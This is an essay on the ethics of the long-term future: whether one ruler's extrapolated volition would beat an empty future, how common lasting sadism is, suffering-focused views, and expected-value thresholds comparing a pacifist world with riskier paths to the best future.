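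In *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* (April 2026), Habryka addresses both questions by imagining that one ruthless man decides the whole future. His claim is about what that man would want after a great deal of reflection, which is called his extrapolated volition.

### What a person would want on reflection

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) introduced the idea with a man called Fred, who can choose one of two boxes and wants the one with a diamond in it. Fred asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. Someone who knows this and gives him box A does what he asked but doesn't help him. Fred's decision is for box A, but his volition is for box B, because he would have chosen it if he had known where the diamond was.

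Ignorance is one reason people's decisions can differ from their volitions. In *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, Yudkowsky adds that people could also consider more arguments, and understand and control themselves better. Somebody who wants revenge on the Capulets, for example, might give it up after a long talk about what revenge does to a civilisation. Extrapolating a person's volition means working out what they would want after all these improvements. Nobody knows how to do this, even for one person, and Yudkowsky meant it as a goal for a very advanced machine. The word "coherent" in the title refers to combining many people's volitions and acting where they agree, but Habryka considers one person at a time.

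In a harder example, Fred decides to kill Steve and says he has to stop Steve from hurting others, but his real reason is that he hates Steve. Fred believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that the murder is not part of Fred's volition, because a Fred with less hatred would be horrified by it. This seems right, but it depends on Fred's own wish to be better, and the torturer in the flat may have no such wish.

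Yudkowsky argues that people who think humans are too nasty for their considered wishes to be any nicer must be comparing humans with something better, and that this standard came from a human mind. Extrapolation is supposed to draw on the part of a person that recoils from an ugly outcome, not the part that imagined it. This is reassuring about people who dislike their worst impulses, but less so about people who are proud of them.

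### A ruler with nothing left to fear

Habryka claims that the considered wishes of a wicked human would still lead to a much better future than those of a random non-human mammal or a present-day chatbot left to itself, and that this future would be much better than nothing at all. He supposes that the human rules without rivals, has everything he wants, and can learn any fact and make himself wiser. This is a more modest claim than that all minds would agree if they reflected for long enough, which he doesn't believe.

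Dictators who crush rivals to stay in power would then no longer have a reason to. Habryka also thinks that people exaggerate how wicked their enemies' leaders are. Reaching the top of an autocracy takes far more competence than cruelty, and the people who get there still have friends, families and a sense of beauty. Most people also want children, who will want children of their own, and that alone could eventually fill the universe with people.

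A ruler might still cause suffering unintentionally, as happens in factory farming. Habryka replies that the ideal cow for producing meat would be a mass of muscle and fat cells that felt nothing. A ruler who wanted admirers, or enemies to conquer, might similarly find that beings unable to suffer suited the purpose best. If suffering did turn out to be efficient, a ruler with the resources of a galaxy would find a way to avoid it even if they cared about it only very slightly.

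Hatred is harder to dismiss. A ruler could torture a hated enemy for ever, and do the same to thousands of others. Habryka accepts that this would be bad, but it would affect only a small part of a future that might contain trillions of happy people. To outweigh their happiness, the ruler would have to keep creating new victims, and people who hate someone do not usually want more copies of him to exist.

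Habryka would rather include many people's wishes in shaping the future, and he does not conclude that anyone should hand it to whichever ruler seizes it first. He suggests that it might even be right to destroy everything rather than reward someone who had endangered humanity in a race for power. But he would worry much less about a bad person coming to control the future through nobody's particular fault than about an empty future.

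### Would cruelty survive?

Thane Ruthenis, the commenter on Habryka's essay who expects such a future to be worse than extinction, thinks that some people want a hated group to exist so that it can suffer. A religious zealot may want sinners in hell only because he thinks God wants them there, so he might stop wanting it if he lost his faith. But if hell has become part of his idea of a just world, he could still want it after losing his faith.

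Wishes like this may be fairly common. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey that asked 1,084 people whether, if hell did not exist, we should create it to punish evil people with extreme suffering for ever. In the United States, Britain and Pakistan, between 11 and 14 per cent of respondents agreed, answered a separate question by saying that evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever", and thought that at least 1 per cent of humanity deserved it. In China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, between 19 and 25 per cent gave all three answers.

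These people were answering questions about evildoers in general, and they gave up nothing by being harsh. Many might change their minds after an hour in a real hell. But the same work argues that fanatics resist reflection and may still endorse their values after it. It also counts ideological fanaticism as a major cause of eight of the ten worst atrocities since 1800, which suggests that rulers have motives for cruelty besides keeping power. Competition for power contributed to essentially all ten, though, so these cases don't show what the killers would have done if they had felt secure.

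People might also protect their hatred from reflection. One of Habryka's critics imagines a man who realises that if he stopped hating Bob, Bob would suffer less. He can't bear the thought, so he makes sure that reflection never leads him to give up his hatred. The critic thinks this man might well want a trillion Bobs, because no amount of pain would satisfy him and each new victim would bring him a moment's relief. Habryka replied that this sounded more like a compulsion than something a person would endorse. The critic agreed that some people would be happy to be rid of it, but thought others would not.

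The outcome could even depend on the order in which a person changes. A response to Habryka in May 2026 used Hitler as an example. If he first learned enough economics and sociology, he might realise that the Jews had not caused the problems he blamed on them. But if he first gained the power to alter his own mind, he might fix his hatred in place for fear of losing it. Other readers doubted that anyone with a superintelligent adviser would do something so rash without consulting it. Yudkowsky had already used the term "spread" for cases in which a person's extrapolated volition could turn out in several ways. If a machine found too much spread, he wanted it to stop or ask for help instead of guessing.

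A sadist with no particular enemy is a bigger problem for Habryka's argument than a man who hates Bob. Another commenter argued that people who enjoy torture would find beauty and variety in it, as others do in art. Music lovers do not think the world already has enough music, and on this view a sadist would also want new kinds of cruelty, both for himself and for his loved ones to enjoy. Habryka accepted that this case was much trickier but thought such people were extremely rare. He put the probability that Putin was one of them at about 3 per cent.

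One reader suggested that sadists might want only the pleasure, in which case they could have it without any victims, like the deluded sadist in J. J. C. Smart's universe. The reader reasoned that a sadist would probably stop dominating people if it started to make him feel awful. The suggestion would help Habryka's case, but he doubted it, because most people want more than pleasant feelings. A mother, for example, wants her child to be well, and would not settle for a drug that made her believe it.

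All this assumes that the ruler reflects. Zach Stein-Perlman, another commenter, thought the ruler very likely wouldn't, because people don't like changing their minds and might ignore a machine that told them they were bad. Habryka replied that a competent ruler understands the value of intelligence and would have centuries to acquire more. But a ruler could become far more intelligent without questioning his aims, and might use his new abilities to pursue them more effectively. If that is what usually happens, people's current wishes matter more than the wishes they would have on reflection.

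### Guesses and experiments

Several people in these discussions tried to say how common lasting cruelty would be.

| Who made the guess | What it was about | Guess |
|---|---|---|
| The response of May 2026 | People who, even if all-powerful and secure, would hurt others for no strategic reason | 5% to 50% |
| A commenter on that response | People with more sadism than empathy once they were free from pressure | About 1% |
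| The same commenter | The chance that someone who gained supreme power would be like that | About 10% |
| Another commenter | People who would want suffering on a large scale after reflection | Below 5% |
| Habryka | The chance that Putin actively wants people tortured | About 3% |

None of these figures comes from data. They are also estimates of different things, which explains some of the disagreement. The commenter who guessed less than 5 per cent might believe that 5 per cent or more would take revenge on particular enemies, but expected most of those people to create a good future for everyone else.

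People also disagree about whether power attracts cruel people. According to the response of May 2026, people who are unwilling to hurt anyone miss many chances to gain power. That puts kind people at a disadvantage, but it doesn't follow that people who enjoy hurting others have an advantage over those who do it reluctantly. One reader pointed out that baseball players have to run, yet somebody who loves running would do better to take up another sport. A cruel politician also finds it harder to keep allies. But people who like hurting others may seek power because it gives them more opportunities to do so.

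The bug-grinding task mentioned earlier comes from experiments that Erin Buckels, Daniel Jones and Delroy Paulhus published in 2013. They asked 71 people to choose between killing bugs, helping to kill them, cleaning dirty toilets and enduring painfully cold water. About 27 per cent chose to kill the bugs. The bugs had names such as Muffin and Ike, and a hidden barrier kept them safe. People who scored higher on a questionnaire about sadistic impulses were more likely to choose killing, even after the researchers accounted for fear of bugs and sensitivity to disgust.

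In a second experiment, participants could blast an innocent opponent with loud noise. When this took no effort, sadistic participants did it, and so did people with other unpleasant traits, such as psychopathy. But only the sadistic participants were willing to do a boring task first to get the chance.

David Chester and colleagues later ran eight studies with a total of 2,255 people. Those who scored higher for sadism were more aggressive, even towards people who had not provoked them, and enjoyed the aggression more if they thought the victim was suffering. But they felt worse afterwards, so some sadists might be glad to lose the taste for cruelty, as Fred hoped to lose his hatred. Feeling worse may not make them want to lose it, though, since gamblers also feel worse after losing and often want to play again.

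These experiments are good evidence that some ordinary people will go out of their way to hurt someone who has done them no harm. They can't show whether the true proportion is nearer 1 per cent or 50, because the harm was mild, the participants had little time to reflect, and questionnaire scores have no natural cutoff for sadism.

### A trillion people and a few victims

How much these guesses matter depends on how many victims a cruel ruler would create. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a future contains a trillion people, a good life is worth 1, and a tortured life is worth −1,000,000. It would then take a million good lives to make up for one tortured life.

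If the ruler tortures a thousand enemies, their suffering subtracts a billion from the future's value of a trillion. The future keeps 99.9 per cent of its value and is far better than an empty one. But if he tortures 1 per cent of the population, he has ten billion victims, and the total falls to about −10,000 trillion, far below the zero of an empty future.

Now suppose nobody knows whether the ruler will create a certain number of victims or none. The last column of the table shows the minimum probability of victims that would make his future no better, in expectation, than an empty one.

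| Victims | Value, if a future with none is worth 1 | Chance that cancels the expected value |
|---|---|---|
| A thousand people | 0.999 | None, since even certainty leaves it good |
| One person in a million | 0 | 100% |
| One person in 100,000 | −9 | 10% |
| One person in 100 | −10,000 | 0.01% |

With one victim per 100,000 people, a 3 per cent chance of a cruel ruler would leave the future better than an empty one, but a 50 per cent chance would make it much worse, so it matters a great deal whose guess is right. With one victim per 100 people, even a 3 per cent chance would be 300 times too high for the future to be better than an empty one. Habryka therefore has to show, as well as claiming that large-scale sadists are rare, that they would create few victims or that a tortured life is much less bad than this example assumes.

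A larger population doesn't outweigh the suffering of torture victims if their number grows in proportion to it. If it takes a million good lives to make up for each tortured one, one victim per million people cancels the value of the good lives, however large the population is. The number of victims probably wouldn't grow this way if the ruler tortured out of hatred for particular enemies, because a ruler has only so many enemies, but it might if the ruler loved cruelty.

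Even a fixed number of victims could be too many if there were few other people. Thane Ruthenis suggested that a selfish ruler might never create a vast civilisation, and might instead save nearly all his resources to prolong his own life, while keeping a small community that lived and died at his whim. In a community of a million people, a thousand victims would bring the total to about −999 million. Habryka answered that most people want descendants, but a man who expected to live for ever might not feel the need.

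Sharing power would not automatically solve the problem either. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky credits Thomas Cederborg with finding a flaw in one proposal for reconciling people's wishes, under which a randomly chosen person decides everything if negotiations fail. Suppose that 1 per cent of people want to create a hell for everyone else, and that hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. For everyone else, failure is then worth 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 100 = −0.01, which is slightly worse than nothing. The 1 per cent could demand the entire future in return for not creating a hell, and the others would be better off agreeing. Yudkowsky considers this more than enough reason to reject random choice as the fallback. A better rule would let a strong objection from the victims block the torture, as he had originally intended.

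### When no amount of happiness is enough

One of Habryka's critics thought that a future in which a single person was tortured for as long as physically possible would be worse than no future at all. Habryka replied that the question was how many happy lives one victim's suffering could outweigh. Some views that give priority to preventing suffering hold that no number of happy lives could make up for it.

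Ajantaival (2022) defends views he calls minimalist, on which the best world is the one with the least of something bad, such as suffering. On these views, no world can be better than an empty one, although a world in which nobody was ever troubled would be just as good. He considers a paradise in which everybody is blissful except for one person who will have a very small problem. He accepts that, all else equal, a minimalist should prefer that this paradise vanish painlessly before the problem arises.

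Few people will find this easy to believe. Ajantaival suggests that status quo bias may be partly to blame, and proposes a reversal test like Bostrom and Ord's, in which we ask whether to create the paradise from nothing, problem included, rather than whether to end it. The test is persuasive if the problem is torture, but much less so if it is a headache. Someone who would never destroy a world might well hesitate to create one in which a captive is tortured for ever.

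The test also treats ending lives as equivalent to never starting them, because Ajantaival considers only consequences for people's experiences. Many people think the difference is important. Habryka's critic also made this distinction, and said that people who already exist have goals that matter and should be able to decide which risks to take.

Ajantaival's best argument is that the alternative also has appalling implications. If enough happiness can make up for any suffering, it could be right to create a small population in hell in order to make an enormous, almost perfectly happy population slightly happier. Anyone who thinks a finite amount of happiness, such as a million good lives, can outweigh torture has to accept this or explain why happiness cannot simply be added up.

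A compromise is that happiness can make up for headaches and grief but not for torture. This would permit the paradise with the headache and rule out the hell. But pain comes in degrees, so at some point a tiny increase would have to turn pain that happiness can outweigh into pain that it can't. It is hard to believe that such a point exists, though perhaps no harder than to believe either of the alternatives.

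Despite his views on imaginary paradises, Ajantaival opposes trying to empty the real world. He recommends treating non-violence as practically absolute, because terrible futures become more likely when people abandon it. He is also unsure whether other civilisations would cause more suffering than humans if they took over the resources humans left behind. A minimalist could therefore be a committed pacifist. She would rank the pacifist world above an otherwise similar violent one, but below an empty one if anyone in the pacifist world still grieved.

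In *CEV*, Tomasik applied similar priorities to extrapolated volition. He feared that some people's wish to see members of other religions in eternal torment would survive reflection, just as people still disagree about abortion after long thought. He also thought that a future run by machines with worthless goals might contain less suffering than one directed by humans. A reader replied that people who want others tortured want it much less than the victims want to avoid it. This is a good reason to expect that a fair combination of everyone's wishes would forbid torture, but it would not protect anyone from a single ruler. By 2013–14, Tomasik had become more sympathetic to compromise between people with different values but was still apprehensive about the result.

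### What would be bad about an empty future

Comparing a cruel future with an empty one also requires a view of what is bad about an empty one. Philosophers who write about human extinction distinguish the process of dying out from the absence of people afterwards.

According to equivalence views, extinction is no worse than the way it comes about. It would be terrible if everybody died in agony, but it might not be bad at all if everybody freely decided not to have children. The philosopher Jan Narveson accepted this and concluded that people have no duty to keep humanity going. Someone who agrees with him has no reason to accept a cruel future merely to avoid an empty one, but would still have a strong reason to object to killing eight billion people to prevent the cruel one.

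On further-loss views, the absence of people would also be bad in itself. Derek Parfit thought that losing all future generations would be much worse than the deaths themselves, although most people in the surveys described earlier did not at first share his view. Henry Sidgwick, a Victorian utilitarian, thought it would be the greatest conceivable crime for everyone to refuse to have children. Other philosophers regret the end of art, of unfinished projects such as a complete scientific theory of the universe, or of the only beings known to act for moral reasons.

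These reasons apply differently to a cruel future. If extinction is bad because happy lives are lost, that reason doesn't apply when the lives would have been miserable. Somebody who cared enough about art and science might prefer a cruel future in which both continued to extinction, but it would be strange to tell the torturer's victims that the survival of art and science made their suffering worthwhile.

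Pro-extinctionists believe it would be better if there were no people, usually because they think life contains too much suffering or that humans do too much harm to other species. Most reject killing as a way to bring this about. David Benatar, for example, accepts extinction only if it happens because people stop having children. A pacifist world would suit him better than the present one, since nobody in it would try to hasten extinction by force.

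The supposedly empty future may not be empty. Habryka compares the ruler's future with one shaped by minds that do not share human values, and if those minds were conscious, what happened to them would matter. Some philosophers would count them as humanity's descendants if they had a moral status comparable to ours. A future full of such machines could be better than an empty one if they were contented, or as bad as anything a human tyrant might create if they suffered.

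### What pacifism would leave in place

In a pacifist world, nobody would torture Bob, build a hell for sinners or find new beauty in cruelty. Nobody would use violence for profit either, the way King Leopold II of Belgium's agents did in the Congo. That atrocity is one of the two in the list of ten that fanaticism did not mainly cause. Whether a ruler reflected, and in what order he learned things, would matter less, because he would have no cruel wishes to preserve.

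This protection may become more valuable with time. Disease, accidents and starvation still do more harm than deliberate violence, but *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* argues that better technology will gradually change this. Science has already made deaths from infection and hunger much rarer, and it gives people more power to get what they want. If some of them want suffering, deliberate harm could become the main kind.

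Pacifism would not protect anyone from indifference. One of Habryka's readers worried less about sadists than about a ruler who did not care about some group's suffering. Most people's sympathy is already limited enough for that. Since violence here means force against a person's will, a world without violence might still have factory farms. Its inhabitants might also run conscious computer programs for years without asking whether the programs were miserable.

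People could also suffer from neglect. Dictators today need at least some of their subjects fed and educated, because somebody has to do the work. A ruler with machines to do everything could stop providing food without striking anyone. Pacifists would not rise up against him, and although he would not use violence to keep them out of his granaries, a good lock might be enough.

The commenter on Habryka's essay who raised this danger may be right that a ruler who had such machines and cared even slightly about people would make them extremely rich. But people can lose the wish to hurt others without gaining any wish to help them. Even if nobody wished anyone harm, a vast industry might rely on conscious workers who suffered as badly as the captive in the flat. On the earlier numbers, one such worker for every million happy people would cancel all the happiness.

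## Weighing a smaller loss against a risk of losing everything

Even a pacifist world without such industries might be less good than the best world, but people who hold out for the best may end up with nothing. In the first numerical example, a guaranteed pacifist world worth 80 was a better choice than a 70 per cent chance of the best world, worth 100, and a 30 per cent chance of an empty world. The answer may change if the pacifist world is less good, success is more likely or failure is worse, and a short formula gives the point where it changes.

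### The threshold

Suppose people can either have a pacifist world for certain or take a gamble that produces the best world with probability *q* and otherwise fails. Let *P*, *B* and *F* stand for the values of the pacifist world, the best world and the failure. The gamble's expected value is *qB* + (1 − *q*)*F*, which equals *F* + *q*(*B* − *F*). It is greater than *P* when

*q* > (*P* − *F*) ÷ (*B* − *F*).

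The right-hand side measures how far the pacifist world is along the way from failure to the best world. In the table below, the best world is always worth 100, and the cruel world is twice as bad as in earlier examples.

| Value of the pacifist world | If the gamble fails | Calculation | *q* must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | Violent world, 60 | 20 ÷ 40 | 50% |
| 80 | Empty world, 0 | 80 ÷ 100 | 80% |
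| 80 | Cruel world, −100 | 180 ÷ 200 | 90% |
| 20 | Empty world, 0 | 20 ÷ 100 | 20% |
| 20 | Cruel world, −100 | 120 ÷ 200 | 60% |

If failure leaves people in a world like ours, an even chance of success is enough to justify trying for the best. If failure leaves an empty world, the required chance depends heavily on how good the pacifist world is. But if failure is bad enough, the quality of the pacifist world hardly matters. When failure means a cruel world valued at −10,000, the required chance is 99.8 per cent for a pacifist world worth 80 and still 99.2 per cent for one worth 20.

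When failure means an empty world, the threshold is the pacifist world's value as a percentage of the best future's. Moorhouse and MacAskill define such percentages by asking which gamble between the best future and extinction would be as good as the future being valued, so people who use the formula in this case only get back the judgement they started with. They learn something new from it when failure wouldn't leave the world empty, or when the pacifist world isn't safe.

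### A peace that might not last

The Moriori kept their peace for centuries before invaders took their islands. Suppose a pacifist world worth 80 has a 90 per cent chance of lasting and a 10 per cent chance of leaving an empty world worth 0. Its expected value is 0.9 × 80 = 72. A non-pacifist world worth 100 would then need a 72 per cent chance of lasting to match it, rather than 80 per cent.

The collapse could be worse than that, because the few people whom the change had missed might take over a population that could not resist them and create a cruel world worth −100. The pacifist world is then worth 0.9 × 80 + 0.1 × (−100) = 62. A gamble with a 70 per cent chance of the best world and a 30 per cent chance of an empty one is now worth more. The pacifist world would need a more than 94.4 per cent chance of lasting to be worth more than that gamble, or more than 87.5 per cent if its collapse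 left nobody alive.

The best world might collapse too. If it also had only a 90 per cent chance of lasting, and the collapse of either world would leave an empty one, the gamble would be worth 0.7 × 0.9 × 100 = 63, less than the pacifist world's 72. So the risk of collapse counts against pacifism only to the extent that pacifists are easier to destroy than the people of the best world would be. All these figures also leave out the value of the good years before a collapse. A pacifist world that lasted for half of its possible history would have achieved about half of its value.

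### Is a pacifist world an OK outcome?

Bostrom proposed a rule of thumb, which he called maxipok, that avoids most of this arithmetic. Under this rule, people who want to do good impartially should maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He defined an existential catastrophe as the premature extinction of intelligent life that began on Earth, or the permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable development.

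Bostrom divides these catastrophes into four classes. Humanity may die out before reaching "technological maturity", which is roughly the most advanced technology that a civilisation could have. It may survive but never reach maturity, which he calls permanent stagnation. It may reach maturity in a way that is dismally and irreparably flawed. Or it may reach maturity with good prospects and then ruin them.

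A pacifist world might belong to any of these classes or to none. If pacifists gave up research and farmed contentedly for a million years, their world would be an example of what Bostrom calls plateauing. *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* describes this as a kind of stagnation in which progress levels off far below technological maturity. If pacifists spread to other stars and lived wonderful lives there but wrote little war poetry, they would have an OK outcome.

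Toby Ord, who devised the reversal test with Bostrom, defines an existential catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential. *The precipice* (Ord, 2020) describes three kinds: extinction, the permanent collapse of civilisation, and an "unrecoverable dystopia", in which civilisation survives but remains stuck in a form "with little or no value". According to an EA Forum article, he divides such dystopias by how many of their inhabitants want them. Only some people want an enforced dystopia, like the one in Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, while nobody wants an undesired one and most people want a desired one.

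Pacifism would prevent many enforced dystopias, because secret police who refused to hurt anyone would frighten few people into obeying. It would also end the article's example of a dystopia that nobody wants, which comes from Scott Alexander. Everyone in it must give themselves painful electric shocks for eight hours a day, and must join in killing anyone who breaks either rule. They all hate the system, but each is afraid to be the first to stop. Pacifists could stop safely, because nobody would carry out the killing. But they could still collectively exhaust a fishery or an aquifer, as people do now, even if none of them wanted to.

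The main danger for pacifists is a desired dystopia. Ord's examples include worlds whose people never recognise some serious injustice, and worlds whose people replace themselves with machines that cannot feel. A peaceful people who kept conscious workers in misery and never noticed would be an example of the first. Ord also accepts that permanently keeping things as they are now could be a catastrophe, if people could have done far better. He compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child. The child does not suffer at the time, but may lose most of the life they could have had.

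The New Republic's *The Heavy Price of Longtermism* objects to this way of thinking. Longtermists believe that the effects of present actions on the distant future are extremely important morally. According to the article, they would have to regard a peaceful, ecologically balanced paradise on Earth, lasting hundreds of millions of years, as a catastrophe as great as nuclear war. Some longtermists would, if they thought value grew with the number of happy people and the paradise prevented people from settling the stars. But they would be comparing the paradise with the future that settling the stars might have brought. Nobody living in the paradise would have any reason to wish for a nuclear war instead, and a longtermist who thinks that value has an upper limit may consider it close to the best that people could achieve.

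Bostrom and Ord both define an existential catastrophe by the potential people lose, which makes it hard to classify a bad regime that people have a slight chance of escaping. If they do escape, they had not lost their potential permanently. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, avoid this difficulty by defining an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value. Under this definition, entering the regime is one catastrophe, and losing the last hope of escape is another. They call an event that greatly increases the future's expected value an existential eucatastrophe.

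On this definition, whether pacifism is a catastrophe depends on the expected value of the future without it. A permanent pacifist world worth 20 would remove 71 per cent of that value if it was 70, but quadruple it if it was 5. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, suggests that definitions based on potential amount to the same thing in theory, once we understand potential in the best way. If she is right, even Ord's later definition requires a view about what would happen without the change.

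| Definition | Permanent pacifist world worth 80 | Permanent pacifist world worth 20 |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | OK, as long as people reach technological maturity | A catastrophe if losing 80 per cent of the potential counts as drastic |
| Ord | OK, since most of the potential remains | A borderline case, since he says that "very little remains" after a catastrophe |
| Cotton-Barratt and Ord | OK, since it cannot cost more than a fifth of the expected value | Either a catastrophe or a eucatastrophe, depending on what people were heading for |

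The borderline case is awkward for maxipok. Suppose a pacifist world worth 20 counts as OK. Because it is certain, someone following the rule would choose it over a 99 per cent chance of the best world. If it counts as a catastrophe instead, the same person would prefer even a 1 per cent chance of the best world, because any chance of an OK outcome is better than none. Someone maximising expected value would take the gamble only if the chance of the best world were above 20 per cent. Maxipok sorts outcomes into only two groups, so its threshold for gambling can be too high or too low.

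### Futures between good and worthless

MacAskill and Assadi (2026), in *Beyond Existential Risk*, reject maxipok for a similar reason. In one of their examples, terrorists may soon be able to kill everyone with biological weapons. A strong world government would eliminate a 1 per cent risk of extinction, but it would make all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable by reducing freedom and diversity. Someone who followed maxipok would set up the government and make the future worse on average.

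They split the effect of any action into two parts. The first is the change in the chance of avoiding catastrophe, multiplied by the value a surviving future would otherwise have had. The second is the change in the value of a surviving future, multiplied by the new chance of getting one. The right-hand column of the table applies this split to people who give up a 70 per cent chance of the best world for the certainty of a pacifist one.

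| | World government | Pacifist world |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of avoiding catastrophe | Rises from 99% to 100% | Rises from 70% to 100% |
| Value of a surviving future | Falls from 100 to 95 | Falls from 100 to 80 |
| Gain from greater safety | 1 | 30 |
| Loss from lower quality | 5 | 20 |
| Overall effect | −4 | +10 |

Both choices give up some quality for safety, but only the pacifist world is worth the loss, because it removes a danger thirty times as great as the other choice does. If that danger were below 20 per cent, the pacifist world would not be worth the loss either.

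MacAskill and Assadi think maxipok would make sense if nearly all likely futures were either almost worthless or extremely good, with little difference in quality among the good ones. They consider three reasons for believing this. The first is that any sufficiently good civilisation may eventually reach a nearly ideal state. The second is that value may have a low upper limit, which most surviving civilisations would approach. The third is that the best use of matter and energy may be thousands of times better than nearly any other, so that a future is worth very little unless people find that use.

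Each of these would also change the value of a pacifist world. On either of the first two, it would be worth close to 100, so people would need to be nearly certain of success before they risked it. On the third, it would probably be worth less than 1, unless pacifists happened to find the best use of their resources, so even a small chance of the best world would be worth taking.

MacAskill and Assadi doubt all three. They reply to the first that an immortal dictator could learn what was good and not care, or could avoid learning it. They are agnostic about the third. In one survey, over half of respondents called their most intense experience at least twice as intense as the next most intense. But perceived loudness and brightness seem to increase much more slowly than the physical strength of a sound or light, and pleasure may work the same way. MacAskill and Assadi add that different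 groups may divide the future's resources and use some well and some badly, which would leave the future as a whole somewhere in between.

Forethought's summary, *Against Maxipok*, suggests that people should look for any decision that could change the expected value of the future by at least one part in a thousand. A reader of the forum version replied that Bostrom had called maxipok at best a rule of thumb, and that examples like the world government refute only the stronger claim that nearly everyone should be guided by it. This is fair to Bostrom, but the rule of thumb fails in cases like universal pacifism, which could greatly change both how likely people are to survive and how well they live if they do.

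### Surviving and flourishing

In *Better Futures*, MacAskill argues that improving the futures in which humanity survives may matter more than making survival more likely. By survival he means avoiding near-term catastrophes that would leave the future with almost no value, including a takeover by worthless machines. He uses figures close to his own views: an 80 per cent chance that humanity survives this century, and surviving futures that are on average only 10 per cent as good as the best one.

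Removing all the danger would then add 20 percentage points to the chance of a future worth 10 per cent of the best possible one, a gain of 2 per cent of the best future's value. Making the future ideal whenever people survive would add 90 per cent of that value to a future they have an 80 per cent chance of reaching, a gain of 72 per cent, or 36 times as much. Raising the value of a future in which people survive from 10 to 12.5 per cent would do as much good as removing all the danger.

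| Chance of survival | Average quality of surviving futures | How much more there is to gain from quality |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 10% | 36 times |
| 95% | 5% | 361 times |
| 99% | 1% | 9,801 times |

If *s* is the chance of survival and *v* the average quality, the last column is *s*(1 − *v*) ÷ ((1 − *s*)*v*). This is greater than 1 whenever *s* is greater than *v*. People who expect quality to be 10 per cent should therefore see more to gain from improving quality than from raising the chance of survival if they put that chance above 10 per cent.

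In the threshold, *q* is the chance of reaching the best world, and most futures in which humanity survives will not reach it. Someone who thinks humanity has an 80 per cent chance of surviving could easily make the mistake of setting *q* at 80 per cent when deciding whether to refuse the pacifist world. On MacAskill's figures, the expected value of carrying on as we are is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so even a pacifist world worth 20 would be more than twice as good.

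However, a pacifist world might also have the flaws that MacAskill expects, such as injustice to conscious machines. If it were safe but no better than the average surviving future, it would be worth 10, and becoming pacifist would raise the expected value only from 8 to 10. If peace also made people so dull or complacent that they lost more than a fifth of that value, becoming pacifist would lower the expected value. The case for pacifism is much stronger if peaceful people would also correct their other mistakes.

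MacAskill (2025), in *Should we aim for flourishing over mere survival?*, cites forecasts of about 4 per cent and 1 per cent for human extinction this century, and Ord's figure of 16 per cent for existential catastrophe of any kind. Seth Herd, a reader who works on AI safety, replied that these were far too optimistic, and that people became more pessimistic the longer they thought about the problem. Another reader suspected that pessimists were more likely to take up that work. MacAskill accepts that his argument fails if catastrophe is very likely. If survival had a 20 per cent chance and the average surviving future was 50 per cent as good as the best, there would be four times as much to gain from making survival more likely as from making the future better.

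MacAskill also argued that a world which narrowly escapes disaster is probably badly run, so its future will be worse than average. A reader called Larks disagreed, arguing that competition between companies and countries creates danger but has also produced much of human progress, so a single world power might be safer but less successful. MacAskill replied that competition may do less good once there is little left to discover in science and the economy. A world of pacifists would be an interesting test of this dispute, because people could compete as fiercely as ever in trade, science and elections without any danger of the losers starting a war.

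Another reader, JackM, pointed out that getting through one century is not enough, because people could still die out in the next. MacAskill answered that later dangers reduce the value of safety now and the value of better futures by the same proportion, so they don't affect the comparison. Later dangers do matter to someone choosing a pacifist world, because that world could last only if its children stayed peaceful. JackM also noted that survival is good only if the future is good.

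The 2026 response *Thoughts on William MacAskill's Better Futures* develops this last point. If people may spread suffering wildlife to other planets or punish wrongdoers too harshly, some surviving futures will be worse than an empty one. A model in which every factor lies between 0 and 1 therefore leaves out the worst cases. The response also doubts that anyone can predict how present choices will affect a future transformed by AI. MacAskill had already said that the strongest objection to his view is the difficulty of finding anything useful to do. In the *Discussion Thread* for a forum debate in March 2025, Owen Cotton-Barratt partly rejected the choice between safety and quality, because a lot of work affects both. Ending violence would certainly affect both the safety and the quality of the future.

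### If people can change their minds

The threshold formula treats both options as final, but people might move from a pacifist world to a better one later. Suppose a pacifist world worth 80 has an even chance of becoming the best world, worth 100, without risking what it already has. Its expected value is then 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90, and the threshold for gambling instead rises from 80 to 90 per cent. For a pacifist world worth 20 with the same prospects, the threshold rises from 20 to 60 per cent.

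MacAskill uses the word "viatopia" for a state from which society can guide itself towards the best outcomes, whatever they turn out to be. He thinks it would have very little existential risk, many moral views, many open possibilities and careful decision-making. A pacifist world would provide some of that safety. Whether it kept the other advantages would depend on how people became peaceful. People who were pacifists by conviction and welcomed criticism would leave more possibilities open than people made peaceful by a compulsory treatment that dulled their curiosity.

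Being able to reverse the change is also valuable. Suppose a pacifist world is equally likely to be worth 100 or, because of some unforeseen loss, only 20. If the change is permanent, its expected value is 60. If people can return to a violent world worth 60 when they discover the loss, they get either 100 or 60, an average of 80. The option to return adds 20 points to the expected value, even if they never use it.

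It would help if the change expired after one generation unless people renewed it, as MacAskill and Assadi suggest for some international treaties. But the people voting on renewal would be pacifists, and as with betrization, they might be horrified by the alternative even if the change had been a mistake. Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* observes that a state society can never leave is hard to define, and uses a broader idea, an effect that might easily not have happened but is expected to last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's history. A peace that people could end but never would is persistent in this sense, so a legal right to go back might be worth much less than 20 points.

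People could also keep both options open by waiting. If the violent world has a 1 per cent chance each year of ending in an empty one, waiting a decade loses almost 10 per cent of the future's expected value. That loss may be worth accepting if people use the time to find out whether a treatment destroys daring as well as cruelty, but not if they only continue a general discussion.

### Disagreement about value

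So far, each example has used one value for the pacifist world, but that value differs between moral theories. Suppose someone thinks two theories are equally likely to be right. The pacifist world is worth 80 on the easygoing theory and 20 on the demanding one, and both theories value the best world at 100 and an empty world at 0. The average value of the pacifist world is then 50, so the threshold is 50 per cent.

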